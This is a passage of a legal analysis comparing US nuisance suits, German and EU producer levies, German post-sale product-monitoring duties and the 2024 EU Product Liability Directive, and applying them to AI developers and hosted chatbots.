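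Justice Edmondson, the only dissenter, agreed that the judgment could not stand but wanted to send the case back for a jury trial. He thought that false statements to Oklahoma doctors could amount to a public nuisance if they had harmed the public. The trial judge had found that J&J told doctors in its marketing that patients who asked for higher doses or came back early for more were often not addicted. J&J called their condition "pseudoaddiction" and recommended more opioids. Oklahoma doctors testified that they had relied on misleading information from the company. Edmondson would have limited the damages to the harm that J&J itself had caused in the state.

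This is a good answer to the majority's argument about control. A drug company controls what it tells doctors, even if it cannot control what a patient does with a pill, and Oklahoma was complaining about the marketing. The majority replied that a failure to warn belongs under product liability law. As Edmondson pointed out, it did not say whether the state had ever had a product liability claim of its own. A patient might sue over an addiction, but that would not pay for a state's treatment programmes.

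A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers would also have a weaker argument that it lacks control, because it can still observe and change the product while people use it. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download is closer to J&J's position.

### Plastic in the Buffalo River

In November 2023 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued PepsiCo and its snack subsidiary Frito-Lay. She alleged that PepsiCo generated 17% of the plastic waste in and near the Buffalo River, according to Claims Journal (2024). Her office's survey found three times as much packaging from PepsiCo as from McDonald's, the next largest source. James also accused PepsiCo of failing to warn people about plastic pollution and of misleading them about its efforts to reduce it. In 2019 the company announced a goal of cutting the new plastic in its drinks bottles by 35%, but its use of new plastic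 allegedly rose by 5%.

In *People v PepsiCo, Inc* (2024), Justice Emilio Colaiacovo of the New York Supreme Court in Erie County, a trial court, dismissed the whole case. He wrote that PepsiCo had not polluted the river: "Other people did!" They had littered despite nearby recycling bins, recycling messages on the packaging and laws against littering. He compared PepsiCo to a parking garage in an earlier New York case. A driver leaving the garage had hit pedestrians, and the state's highest court refused to hold the garage liable for a driver it could not control.

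James argued that PepsiCo should have foreseen the damage. Judge Colaiacovo ruled that foreseeing harm does not create a duty to prevent it. He relied on the 2001 ruling in favour of gun manufacturers, which later complicated the car theft litigation against Hyundai and Kia. That ruling fits PepsiCo's case better than theirs, because PepsiCo's bottles and wrappers worked as designed and the judge saw no defect in them.

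He also doubted that a warning or less plastic would have helped, since people might have thrown the packaging into the river anyway. In his view, any limits on plastic were for the legislature or the executive to set, and neither had done so. He rejected the deception claims partly because a company's hopes for the future are not false statements of fact.

Colaiacovo acknowledged that he had to accept the state's allegations as true at that stage, yet he criticised the state for offering no "discernible proof" and complained that he had never received the full survey. These objections would have made more sense after the two sides had exchanged evidence. They probably did not change the result, because the number of PepsiCo bottles in the river would not matter if PepsiCo owed no duty.

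New York appealed in December 2024. James said the judge had "erroneously applied the law and facts", according to AFP's *New York appeals dismissed PepsiCo plastic pollution suit* (2024). The appeal was still pending in March 2026, when the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, gave PepsiCo until May 8 to file its brief (*People of the State New York v PepsiCo, Inc*, 2026).

Baltimore brought a similar suit against PepsiCo, Coca-Cola and others, but Judge Audrey Carrión dismissed the city's last claim against PepsiCo in July 2026. Winters (2026), in *Plastic pollution is putting an old legal doctrine to a new test*, quotes her view that companies "conducting lawful activities" should not be liable for a nuisance when other people misuse their products unlawfully. She had put the claim on hold to wait for guidance from Maryland's highest court, which in March 2026 rejected nuisance and other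 claims by local governments against oil companies, according to the law firm Dechert. Weil, the firm that represents PepsiCo, also lists a win in California against Earth Island Institute, an environmental group.

Baltimore had a more promising argument about design in a 2022 suit against tobacco companies. The city said that the Trash Wheel, a machine that collects litter from the water, had picked up almost 12 million cigarette filters since 2014. It alleged that the companies used plastic filters because smokers preferred how they drew smoke, and knew that the filters looked biodegradable. If smokers drop filters because they look harmless, the design encourages the misuse. The Circuit Court for Baltimore City ruled in *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. Phillip Morris USA, Inc* (2025) that state and federal tobacco laws did not block the city's claims. But the court could not treat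 the companies as criminal litterers, because the city had filed no criminal charge.

### A German bill for cigarette filters

A company that sells cigarette filters in Germany has to help pay for sweeping them up, even if it could not have stopped smokers from dropping them. This is a form of producer responsibility, which section 23 of the German Circular Economy Act (*Kreislaufwirtschaftsgesetz*, KrWG) sets out in general terms. Under the section, anyone who develops, makes, processes or sells products should design them to create less waste and ensure that people can recycle or safely dispose of what remains. The duties it lists include taking products back and contributing to the cost of public clean-ups. But other rules specify which companies must do what, so a German city could not bill a drinks company under section 23 alone.

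Article 8 of the EU Single-Use Plastics Directive (2019/904) requires member states to make the producers of certain plastic items pay for cleaning up litter and for informing the public about it. For items such as drinks cups and cigarette filters, producers must also contribute to the cost of public bins. The charges may not exceed the cost of providing these services efficiently. Producers pay only for clean-ups carried out by a public authority or on its behalf, so those that volunteers carry out on their own initiative are not covered.

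Germany put Article 8 into effect with the *Gesetz über den Einwegkunststofffonds* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2023), which created a single-use plastics fund. The Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency, runs the fund, and producers have owed a levy since 2024 (Umweltbundesamt, 2024). According to Ebner Stolz, a tax advisory firm, the first payments were due in 2025, and the levy is separate from the fees companies already pay for household packaging waste. Firework makers start paying in 2027.

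Each producer reports the weight of the products it sold in Germany the previous year and pays a fixed rate on that weight. The fund distributes the money to towns and other public bodies using a points system based on the work they do. The table compares some of the German rates, from a Bundestag paper, with Austria's 2026 charges for similar products, from Interzero (2025).

| Product | Germany, € per kg | Austria, € per kg |
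|---|---|---|
| Drinks cups | 1.236 | 1.274 |
| Bags and film wrappers | 0.876 | 0.551 |
| Wet wipes | 0.061 | 0.013 |
| Balloons | 4.340 | 0.152 |
| Tobacco filters | 8.972 | 2.377 |

Suppose a company sells 100 million loose filters for hand-rolled cigarettes in Germany in a year, and each weighs 0.15 grams (both figures are invented). The filters weigh 15,000 kilograms, so at €8.972 per kilogram the company owes €134,580, or about 0.13 cents per filter. It would owe the same amount however many of its filters end up on the pavement, and a warning on the packet would not reduce it.

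A company like PepsiCo would pay very little for many of its bottles, because the German rate for drinks containers with a refundable deposit is only €0.001 per kilogram, compared with €0.181 for those without one. For 10 million kilograms of containers, the total would be €10,000 with a deposit and €1.81 million without. A deposit gives people a reason to return a bottle instead of throwing it in a river. It doesn't require a change to the packaging, which Colaiacovo had doubted would alter what people did with it.

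The dispute is over how the government sets the rates. They rest largely on the environment agency's model of what each type of litter costs, according to *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme von BVTE und DZV zur Einwegkunststofffondsverordnung*, a joint comment by two tobacco trade associations. In a comment on the act itself, the associations opposed the fund and argued that the rates should be based only on weight. That would probably have helped their members, because filters are light but people drop huge numbers of them, and a street sweeper's work depends more on the number of filters than on their weight.

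Still, the tobacco companies have a point that the rates depend heavily on the model used to set them. Germany and Austria charge almost the same for drinks cups, but the German rate for balloons is more than 28 times the Austrian one. Balloon litter is unlikely to cost that much more to clear up in Germany. Austria also raised its charge for tobacco filters from €0.450 to €2.377 between 2025 and 2026. Germany reviews its rates every three years, according to the Lobbyregister (2026), the German parliament's register of lobbying.

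### Residues from medicines

Producers can be charged for the effects of ordinary use as well as for misuse such as littering. Someone who takes a tablet as prescribed may still excrete some of the drug into the sewers. The EU's Urban Wastewater Treatment Directive (2024/3019) phases in an extra stage of treatment to remove such micropollutants, harmful substances present in tiny amounts. Under Article 9, drug and cosmetics makers must pay 80% of the cost at larger treatment plants, according to DLA Piper's *Legal challenge to the UWWTD's new extended producer responsibility regime* (2026). Each company's share depends on how much of its substances reaches the wastewater and how hazardous they are, which is harder to measure than the weight of a filter.

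The European Commission estimated that the drug and cosmetics industries account for about 92% of the micropollutants entering municipal wastewater, according to Bluefield Research's *EU Provisions to Reshape Wastewater Strategies for Pharma and Cosmetics* (2026). EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, argues that the scheme breaches the polluter-pays, non-discrimination and proportionality principles. If the Commission's estimate is right, charging the two industries 80% does not look excessive, although the industries responsible for the other 8% of micropollutants pay nothing. If the true share were 50%, drug and cosmetics makers would be paying for other people's pollution, as J&J would have done in Oklahoma.

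No court has yet decided whether the charge is lawful. In March 2025 a cosmetics association asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul it for cosmetic products, as EUR-Lex's *Cosmetics Europe v Parliament and Council* (2025) records. Drug companies and their associations brought similar actions. In February 2026 the court dismissed these suits as inadmissible, which water utilities welcomed in EurEau's *General Court of the European Union dismisses lawsuits* (2026). According to Renewable Matter, the companies had not shown the individual interest needed to challenge the directive, because it does not name or directly target them.

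The dispute then moved to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, by two routes. A group of drug companies appealed, as their law firm, Clifford Chance, announced in *ECJ Proceedings* (2026). According to McCann FitzGerald's *Is the polluter paying?*, an Irish High Court judge also referred questions about the scheme on May 20, 2026. Two Irish drug industry associations had brought that case in October 2025. The Irish route may be more useful to the industry, because a national court can ask whether a directive is valid even when the companies cannot challenge it directly.

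The directive also faces political pressure. The European Parliament's *Implementation of the Urban Wastewater Treatment Directive* (June 2026) discussed the risk to the supply of medicines. A charge based on quantity and hazard does not depend on a drug's price, so it could fall hardest on makers of cheap, widely used medicines.

### Paying without being at fault

These charges avoid most of the problems that defeated Oklahoma and New York. A public body does not have to show that the producer was careless, that the product was defective or that anyone in particular was harmed. The producer's lack of control after the sale does not matter, because it only has to pay for the clean-up. The German levy also limits a producer's liability, because each bill covers one year's sales. A producer with 3% of a product's sales pays 3% of the levy for that product.

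But the money goes to public bodies, not to injured people. If a toddler swallows a cigarette filter and needs hospital treatment, the German fund pays the family nothing. They would have to bring an ordinary claim and prove the things that the levy doesn't require anyone to prove. The levy gives companies a reason to use less plastic, but it does little to reward other kinds of care. Two companies that sell the same weight of filters owe the same amount, even if one of them gives away pocket ashtrays.

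American judges often tell states to ask their legislatures for this kind of remedy, but a statute can also fail in court. New York passed a Climate Change Superfund Act that would make fossil fuel companies contribute $75 billion over 25 years to the cost of climate damage. A federal court struck it down on August 31, 2026 (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*). The judge found the act legally "indistinguishable" from a suit that New York City had brought against oil companies, according to NYPIRG (2026), a campaign group that supports the law. The state is appealing (*New York appeals climate Superfund rulings with $75 billion funding plan*, 2026).

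The ruling is probably less of a threat to a state charge on litter, because a bottle on a Buffalo riverbank is a much more local matter than climate pollution. One of the Maryland court's reasons for rejecting the claims against oil companies was that federal law governs pollution that crosses state lines.

### What a levy on AI misuse would have to measure

A similar levy could make AI companies pay part of the public cost of misuse of their products. Unlike the bills that would make AI developers liable in court, it would not require anyone to trace a particular injury to a particular model. But it would need reliable figures for the cost of the misuse, the share AI caused and the amount of the product each company supplied.

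Software that imitates a person's voice is a useful example because its function is fairly narrow. Suppose police forces spend €40 million a year investigating fraudulent calls that use imitated voices, and a quarter of that spending would be unnecessary without the software. The levy would have to raise €10 million a year. If companies supply 2 billion minutes of imitated speech a year, the rate is half a cent per minute, and a company that supplies 300 million minutes owes €1.5 million. These figures are invented, and each would be difficult to obtain in practice.

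The quarter might be the hardest to estimate. Fraudsters telephoned people long before this software existed, so the police would need to know how many of the calls would have happened anyway. They would also have to recognise an imitated voice, often without a recording. Litter is easier to study because someone can count the bottles along a river, and many still carry a brand name.

Minutes of speech may also be a poor basis for the charge. One cigarette filter is about as likely as another to end up on the street, but an audiobook publisher may use thousands of minutes harmlessly while a fraudster needs only two. A charge on the amount of text a chatbot produces would have the same problem. It might be better to charge for each voice that a customer copies without proof of the speaker's consent, and to charge almost nothing when the company has checked for consent. Like the low German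 rate for bottles with a deposit, this would reward a system that prevents the harm.

The authorities would also have to decide who counts as the producer. One company may develop a model, another adapt it and a third sell the finished app. Charging all three for the same minute of speech would count it three times. Some people would pay nothing because they run freely available models on their own computers, where nobody records the use. If half the fraudulent calls came from such models, the paying companies would cover €5 million of costs that their products had not caused. The government could halve the rate, but taxpayers would then have to cover the remaining €5 million.

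A levy based on the misuse each company detects would penalise the companies that look hardest. A company that checks every account will find more fraud than one that checks none, even if its customers are more honest. To compare companies fairly, independent inspectors would have to test a comparable sample from each, and they would need access to private conversations or recordings.

Even an accurate levy of this kind would fund the police, not compensate a pensioner who sent her savings to a fraudster. A legislature could set aside part of the money for victims, but officials would then have to decide who had lost money, how much, and whether an imitated voice had caused the loss.

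## The German duty to watch a product after sale

Injured people whom a levy leaves out can turn to German tort law, which starts from section 823 of the Civil Code. Its first paragraph makes people pay damages if they intentionally or negligently injure someone's life, body, health, freedom, property or a similar right. Like the American economic loss rule, it excludes purely financial loss. But German courts have derived from it a duty to monitor products after sale, which is broader than most American rules on post-sale warnings.

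### Four duties from one paragraph

Section 823 does not mention products, and a maker seldom injures anyone directly, because the harm happens when somebody uses the product. Brenner's (2025) dissertation on monitoring smart products, *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht im digitalen Zeitalter*, explains that courts relied on the general principle that anyone who creates a danger must take necessary and reasonable precautions to protect others. The courts derived four duties for makers from this principle.

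Three of the maker's duties apply before the sale. The maker must choose a safe design, control production well enough to keep faulty units off the market, and instruct users about the dangers that remain. In 1968 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, made these duties much easier to enforce. A vet had vaccinated a farmer's chickens against fowl pest, but the vaccine was infected and more than 4,000 birds died. The farmer had no contract with the vaccine's manufacturer and could not see what had gone wrong in its factory. According to the University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*, the court required the manufacturer to show that it was not at fault. Section 823 still requires fault, but a separate statute imposes liability without it.

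The fourth duty, monitoring, begins with the sale. Schwenzer's *Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers* (1987) traces it to a 1940 case about taxis that a wholesaler had assembled from American parts. The brakes had a design fault that the wholesaler could not have recognised at first, but customers' complaints then accumulated. The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest court at the time, held the wholesaler liable for a later accident. Once the wholesaler recognised the danger, it had to do everything that could reasonably be expected of it to prevent harm.

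That rule had little effect on a company that never learned of the danger. The Federal Court of Justice addressed this problem in March 1981, in two cases about fungicides for apple scab, a disease that spoils fruit. The fungus had become resistant, so the sprays no longer worked. An ineffective spray can still cause damage, because a grower who trusts it does not use one that works. The court said that makers of mass-produced goods must watch for harmful properties not yet known, find out what happens when people use the product, and follow developments in the relevant science and technology.

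German lawyers distinguish passive from active monitoring. In passive monitoring, a company collects and evaluates the complaints and accident reports that reach it. In active monitoring, it looks for information itself, for example in specialist journals or by testing samples. How much it must do depends on the case, and Hager, a Munich legal scholar, wrote that no abstract standard exists. As general guidance, Brenner describes the principle that a company must do more, even about unlikely dangers, when the possible injury is more serious, but the effort must be reasonable in relation to the harm it could prevent. Monitoring is often fairly cheap, because a company has to study its existing products anyway to avoid selling further dangerous ones.

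The Honda case of 1986 extended the duty to other companies' products. A motorcyclist had died on a Honda fitted with another firm's handlebar fairing, which could make the motorcycle unstable at high speed. The court held that a maker must monitor accessories that its product needs or that it has provided for, as well as accessories so common that many customers will fit them. Honda did not have to test every object that someone might attach to a motorcycle. The duty also applied to Honda's German sales company, because it was the foreign maker's only representative in Germany.

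### Warning, halting sales and recall

A company that discovers a danger can warn customers, stop selling the product or recall the units already sold. Schwenzer gives the example of a sparkling wine from southern Baden. In 1985 some batches contained up to 54 milligrams per litre of ethylene glycol, a coolant, when 30 milligrams was already a health concern. The winery asked customers through the press and radio to return the bottles, and shops exchanged them or refunded the price without asking for a receipt.

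Managers who do too little can be guilty of a crime. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions of managing directors whose companies kept selling leather sprays after users reported breathing problems. Brenner notes that the court explained in this criminal case why a maker remains responsible after sale, which courts rarely do in civil cases. The maker knows how it built the product and receives the reports of harm, so it is best placed to connect the two.

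Whether a maker must pay for repairs is more controversial. Schwenzer thought a warning was enough if nobody could have known of the danger at the time of sale, because the maker had done nothing wrong. A missing instruction was also easy to supply later. But if the design or production was faulty from the start, only giving a warning would make the customer pay for the maker's mistake. A maker could save money in production and send out a warning afterwards. Customers who kept using the product might even lose part of their claim for ignoring the warning.

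Some courts sympathized with this view. In 1966 an appeals court in Stuttgart made a manufacturer pay for removing roof panels that were shedding lumps of concrete, although nobody had yet been hurt. Other courts rejected such claims. According to *Pflicht zum Rückruf fehlerhafter Produkte*, the Federal Court of Justice did not address the substance of the recall duty until 2008.

That case concerned home-care beds with design faults that could cause a fire or trap the patient. The manufacturer refused to pay for retrofitting them, so a care insurance fund paid and sued to recover the money. The fund lost, according to a summary of the judgment by DGUV (2009), the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers. The court agreed that the manufacturer had to counter the danger to patients' lives and health, particularly because the whole design was faulty. But protecting patients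 did not require a repair at the manufacturer's expense. The fund had a statutory duty to provide safe beds, and the court could expect it to fulfil that duty once the manufacturer had fully informed it of the dangers and how to remove them.

DGUV points out the odd result that a law meant to help patients also relieved the manufacturer. The ruling is less useful to companies than it looks, because it depended on another organisation, the care fund, having both the duty and the means to make the repair. A family with a dangerous toaster has no such organisation to repair it. Brenner also argues that a warning may not be enough when users cannot judge the danger or adapt to it, or when they might ignore the warning and endanger other people.

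### Between misuse and abuse

A company that monitors its product will eventually find people using it in ways it never intended. German courts do not excuse the company just because the user made a mistake. In a 1972 case, a doctor had injected an anaesthetic into an artery instead of a vein, and the patient needed an amputation. The manufacturer had warned against this, but the Federal Court of Justice considered the warning inadequate for such a dangerous drug, since doctors could not rule out the mistake with certainty. The doctor's carelessness did not relieve the manufacturer of liability.

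The court did not require makers to warn against every predictable use. In a 1981 case about young people who had inhaled a refrigerant to get high, it held that the maker did not have to warn them against this. The use had nothing to do with cooling, and the danger came from a deliberate decision to take the substance as a drug.

Eight years later the court reached a different result for an asthma spray. It required the drug company to warn patients of the danger of taking well over the recommended dose. Someone who is struggling to breathe may keep pressing the inhaler if the first few puffs do not help. Such a patient is using the medicine for its intended purpose but takes too much at a moment when careful judgement is difficult.

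The children's tea case of 1991 is closer to the asthma spray case than to the refrigerant case. Parents had let small children suck sweetened tea from a bottle for long periods as a comforter, and the sugar had destroyed the children's teeth. Nobody had designed the tea for this, but giving a child a drink in a bottle is ordinary, and many parents did not know that constant sucking was so harmful. The court required a clear and prominent warning that explained the danger. An instruction that parents could easily overlook among the preparation notes was not enough.

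The outcomes of these cases depended less on whether the company could foresee the conduct than on how closely the conduct was related to the product's ordinary purpose and whether the users knowingly took a risk for reasons of their own. A refrigerant maker can learn that teenagers inhale its product, especially if it monitors the product as it should. German law therefore puts some foreseeable uses outside the maker's responsibility, which an American court that asks only about foreseeability might not do.

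The user's age complicates this line. In a 1998 decision on fireworks that shops could legally sell to minors, the Federal Court of Justice required warnings for both shopkeepers and children. According to Haufe's summary, the warnings had to discourage shopkeepers from selling to primary school children unless an adult would supervise them, and make clear to the children that they needed supervision. A child may deliberately play with a firework without understanding the danger. The young people in the refrigerant case were older, and the maker had not produced the refrigerant for sale to children.

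The refrigerant decision is also little help when the person in danger never chose the risk. The teenagers endangered themselves, but a person whom a stalker tracks with an AirTag did not, and warning the stalker would be useless. Brenner writes that the law is not very clear about how much danger a maker must have created before it has to act on a risk that did not originate with it. This uncertainty affects any product that customers may use to harm others.

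### Monitoring a model the developer still runs

The Federal Court of Justice developed these rules for goods that leave the factory. A hosted AI model stays on computers its developer owns or rents, and customers use it over the internet.

The case for a monitoring duty is stronger for the developer of a hosted model than it was for Honda. Makers' main duties traditionally relate to the moment of sale because they lose most of their control afterwards, as Brenner explains. The developer of a hosted model keeps that control, earns money from each month of use and knows more about the model than any customer. Germany's bill for a new product liability act relies on similar reasoning. Schmidt-Kessel (2026) identifies the move from the factory gate to the maker's control as the bill's central change in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des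 Produkthaftungsrechts*.

Section 823 may also be more important for chatbots than for most products. In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, Wagner (2026) told the Bundestag's legal affairs committee that the new act would not cover a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice, even if it damaged someone's health, because EU law does not treat information as a product. An injured user would need another basis for a claim, and section 823 is an obvious one. Wagner also regards ordinary tort law as the right way to protect personality rights, which include a person's reputation and image.

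The table shows what the duty could involve for a hosted model.

| Step | Ordinary product | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Passive monitoring | Letters from customers, reports from dealers | Complaints, poor ratings and conversations that filters have already flagged |
| Active monitoring | Specialist journals, tests on samples | Online posts about ways round the safeguards, samples of conversations, new tests after each change |
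| Warning | Letters, press notices | A message in the app when the danger arises |
| Halting sales | Stopping deliveries | Switching off a feature or closing access to the model |
| Recall | Repairing or replacing each unit | Changing the model for everyone |

Active monitoring matters more when a developer updates its model often. After an update, earlier complaints may describe a problem that is gone, and the update may have introduced a new one that nobody has reported yet. The Honda rule could also apply to other companies' apps that connect to the model. Brenner considers extending it to software that connects to a product through an open interface. A developer could hardly check thousands of small apps, but it might have to monitor the few that a large share of its customers use.

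A maker whose product passed a safety test before launch would still have to monitor it after sale. In a 2013 case about a water heater, reproduced in Omnilex (2013), the Federal Court of Justice held that a safety mark and a successful spot check did not automatically protect the company from liability. The decision concerned the no-fault statute, but a monitoring duty under section 823 would be pointless if an early test could end it.

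#### Privacy and the volume of use

The most serious objection is that a developer can monitor conversations only by examining what people have written in private. Users tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and crimes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for processing personal data and gives extra protection to information about health. Brenner examines several possible bases, including users' consent, a legal obligation and the company's legitimate interests, but none fits well. Users can refuse consent, a judge-made duty gives little detail about which data a company must examine, and the company's interests must be weighed against the user's.

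The monitoring duty can accommodate part of this objection, because a company only has to take steps that are legally open to it. A court could not hold a developer liable for failing to read messages it had no right to read. The objection is much stronger against employees reading whole conversations than against software that counts certain kinds of request and deletes the text. It has little force against studying complaints, which users send because they want the company to look at them. Brenner separates a duty to evaluate data a company already has from a duty to collect more. A developer that already scans conversations to catch customers who break its terms would struggle to explain why it could not use the results to find dangers to those using its product.

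A company might respond by storing less data so that it has less to evaluate. This would help privacy and is often sensible, but a carmaker that threw away its customers' letters could not claim that it didn't know about their complaints. A fair compromise might be to let the developer delete conversations quickly as long as it keeps a reliable record of how often serious problems occur.

The other objection is the volume of data. Brenner discusses the "endless flood of theoretically available data" as one limit on what a maker can reasonably do. Suppose that a service handles 10 million conversations a day and that 100 of them contain dangerous medical advice. A filter catches 95 of these but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, which is about 10,000. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would contain dangerous advice. Reviewing each one for five minutes would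 take about 840 hours a day, or 105 people working eight-hour shifts. These figures are invented, but false alarms commonly outnumber real cases when a danger is rare.

This calculation is a good argument against making a developer check every conversation by hand. It is a weaker argument against monitoring, because the duty is to discover dangers in the product, not to supervise each customer. A random sample of 300,000 conversations would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the dangerous cases. Brenner also considers sampling as a way to handle the volume of data. Software could do the first check, though it might miss some dangerous cases. Once the developer knows about the problem, it can look for the cause without having to find the other 99 cases from that day.

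#### Which uses the developer must act on

The line between misuse and abuse is harder to draw for a model with no single purpose, and many uses fall between the two. Someone who relies too heavily on a chatbot's advice about a medicine resembles the asthma patient, since the chatbot is meant to give advice. Someone who uses elaborate tricks to get a drug recipe from it, and then takes the drug, is closer to the teenagers with the refrigerant.

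The developer could try to limit its liability by defining the model's purpose narrowly. Ebers, Gsell and colleagues (2025), in *Neue europäische Produkthaftung*, warn that companies might do this, even though the EU's product liability directive also takes foreseeable use into account. The tactic should have limited success under section 823. A maker of children's tea could not have avoided its duty by saying the tea was only for mealtimes if it knew that parents used it differently.

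Brenner does not treat the unpredictability of a self-learning system as enough for liability under section 823. Putting such a system on the market does not in itself breach a duty. This makes monitoring more important, because the developer's failure to react to an emerging danger may be the only fault an injured person can show.

#### When the developer has to change the model

If a hosted model poses a serious danger and a safe change is available, a warning alone would be difficult to defend, even though the care-bed ruling might seem to allow it. Unlike the care fund, which could repair the beds, users of a hosted model cannot repair it. The costs also differ, because a bed manufacturer would have to send someone to each home, while a developer can change the model once for everyone.

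Makers of physical goods already have some of this power. Brenner recalls that the Galaxy Note 7 could catch fire, so Samsung used a software update to stop it from charging, which left owners who had kept the phone unable to use it. He examines when a forced update like this might infringe the owner's rights. A hosted model raises a milder form of this conflict, because a stricter filter can also block harmless requests.

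A better version does not prove that the old one was defective. Brenner rejects that conclusion for products in general, and it would be especially harsh on developers whose software improves every few weeks. But many business customers choose to stay on a fixed version of a model so that their own programs keep working. If the developer discovers a serious danger in that version, changing the newest model will not protect the people who use those programs. The developer would have to warn the business customers and, if they did not move to a safer version, might have to shut the old one down.

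## The 2024 EU Product Liability Directive and its German act

Under section 823, a developer that monitors its model carefully and reacts in time is not liable. Germany's 1989 no-fault statute on defective products implements a 1985 EU directive. Lawyers have long argued about whether the statute covers software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles that question and replaces the 1985 rules. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adapt their law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

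The German government sent its bill to the Bundestag in February 2026. The legal affairs committee issued a recommendation before the vote, which was scheduled for October 8 (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The Bundestag passed the act that week, according to a press release from the governing coalition (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The final act may differ in detail from the February bill, but there was little room to change the substance because the directive generally forbids member states to be stricter or more lenient. Wendehorst (2026) observed in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that the bill was meant to follow the directive exactly but changed its wording considerably. German judges will therefore often have to compare the two texts.

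Austria looks certain to transpose the directive late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that a consultation on the Austrian draft had ended on November 12 and that the government had still not put a bill before parliament. A directive binds states, not private companies, so injured Austrians will have to rely on the old statute until the new one passes. As far as the old statute's wording allows, judges must interpret it in line with the directive.

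In Germany, the 1989 act still governs products that reached the market by December 8, 2026. That cutoff is hard to apply to chatbots because developers update them constantly. Under the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, a substantially modified product counts as newly supplied at the time of the modification. A chatbot launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a substantial update. But where safety law sets no other threshold, an update is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. A developer whose first assessment anticipated steady improvement will argue that none of its updates qualifies.

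### Which AI counts as a product

Software is a product under the new rules, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the company that provides an AI system is its manufacturer. The rules exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a small model as a hobby is exempt, but a company that builds a paid app on that model is liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the app. A company that offers a free chatbot in exchange for users' personal data is normally acting commercially and so does not qualify for the exemption.

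The directive does not, however, treat information as a product. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court ruled that a reader who injured her skin by following the advice could not hold the publisher liable for a defective product.

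The directive covers software but excludes information, and a chatbot is software that produces information. Wagner's view that the act would not cover a chatbot's wrong medical advice is most convincing for a single false statement, which would have done the same harm in a book. It is less convincing when the complaint is about how the program behaved, for example if it kept encouraging a user who was plainly ill. Under the directive's recitals, makers are expected to design software and algorithms "to prevent hazardous product behaviour", and a chatbot behaves mainly through conversation. The courts will have to decide how far the exclusion of information extends.

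Many apps run on another company's model, which counts as a component of the app. If a defect in the model makes the app defective, both companies are liable for the whole damage and can divide the cost between them afterwards. Under the government's bill, the model's developer is not liable if the defect came from the app's design or the app company's instructions. If a company turned a cautious general-purpose model into a "tough love" diet coach by instructing it never to suggest seeing a doctor, the model's developer would have a good defence, unless the model was unsafe even without those instructions.

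### Foreseeable use and crime

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard is closer to the American consumer-expectations test than to the risk-utility test. Among other things, judges must consider the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to learn, and the safety rules that apply to it. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot escape liability through its terms of service.

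The directive's recitals extend foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A later recital, on when courts should presume a defect, treats a use outside the maker's instructions and the product's ordinary use as foreseeable only if it could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

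The word "lawful" separates this approach from the American rulings on stolen cars and AirTags, in which judges treated theft and stalking as foreseeable. A European court that followed the recital closely would not count stalking as a foreseeable use of a tracker. But recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles, and the articles require judges to consider all the circumstances. A victim could also argue that the public is entitled to expect a tracker to have safeguards against stalkers. The directive already takes this approach to hacking, since a product can be defective because it is too easy to attack.

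If a court finds a defect, a third party's crime does not reduce what the company owes the victim under section 14 of the bill. The victim's own carelessness can still reduce the award. In Europe, a company facing a claim over a crime will therefore concentrate on showing that its product was not defective. American companies can still argue that a crime was a superseding cause, as social media companies did successfully after the Buffalo shooting.

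### Learning, updates and control

Under the old rules, courts judged a product as it was when the maker put it on the market. The new rules keep that default, but if the maker retains control of the product after that, courts judge it as it was when that control ended. A maker has control as long as it can supply updates. A hosted model never leaves the developer's control, so the natural reading is that courts should judge it as it was when the injury happened.

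This also weakens a maker's traditional defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the relevant time. Suppose a developer launches a model in January, researchers discover a dangerous weakness in May, and the weakness injures a user in September. Under the old approach, the developer could have argued that the weakness was unknown in January, but now it has to explain why the weakness was still there four months after researchers found it.

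A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. It also remains liable if the defect comes from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety, although the directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates. As under section 823, a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

Models that people download are a harder case because the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. Under the recitals, a maker is not liable for a missing security update that it supplied but the owner failed to install. The developer could still be liable if it knew about a serious weakness and never published a fix.

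### Getting evidence from the developer

An injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. For a chatbot, the developer holds most of the evidence, such as test results, records of changes to the model and reports from other users. German claimants have traditionally had no equivalent of the American discovery process, in which each side can demand large numbers of documents from the other.

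Section 19 of the bill gives them a limited version. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile new documents from its data, and the court can order it to present them in an understandable form. The court can also restrict access to trade secrets. The company can ask for the claimant's evidence too, which in a chatbot case might include a teenager's private messages.

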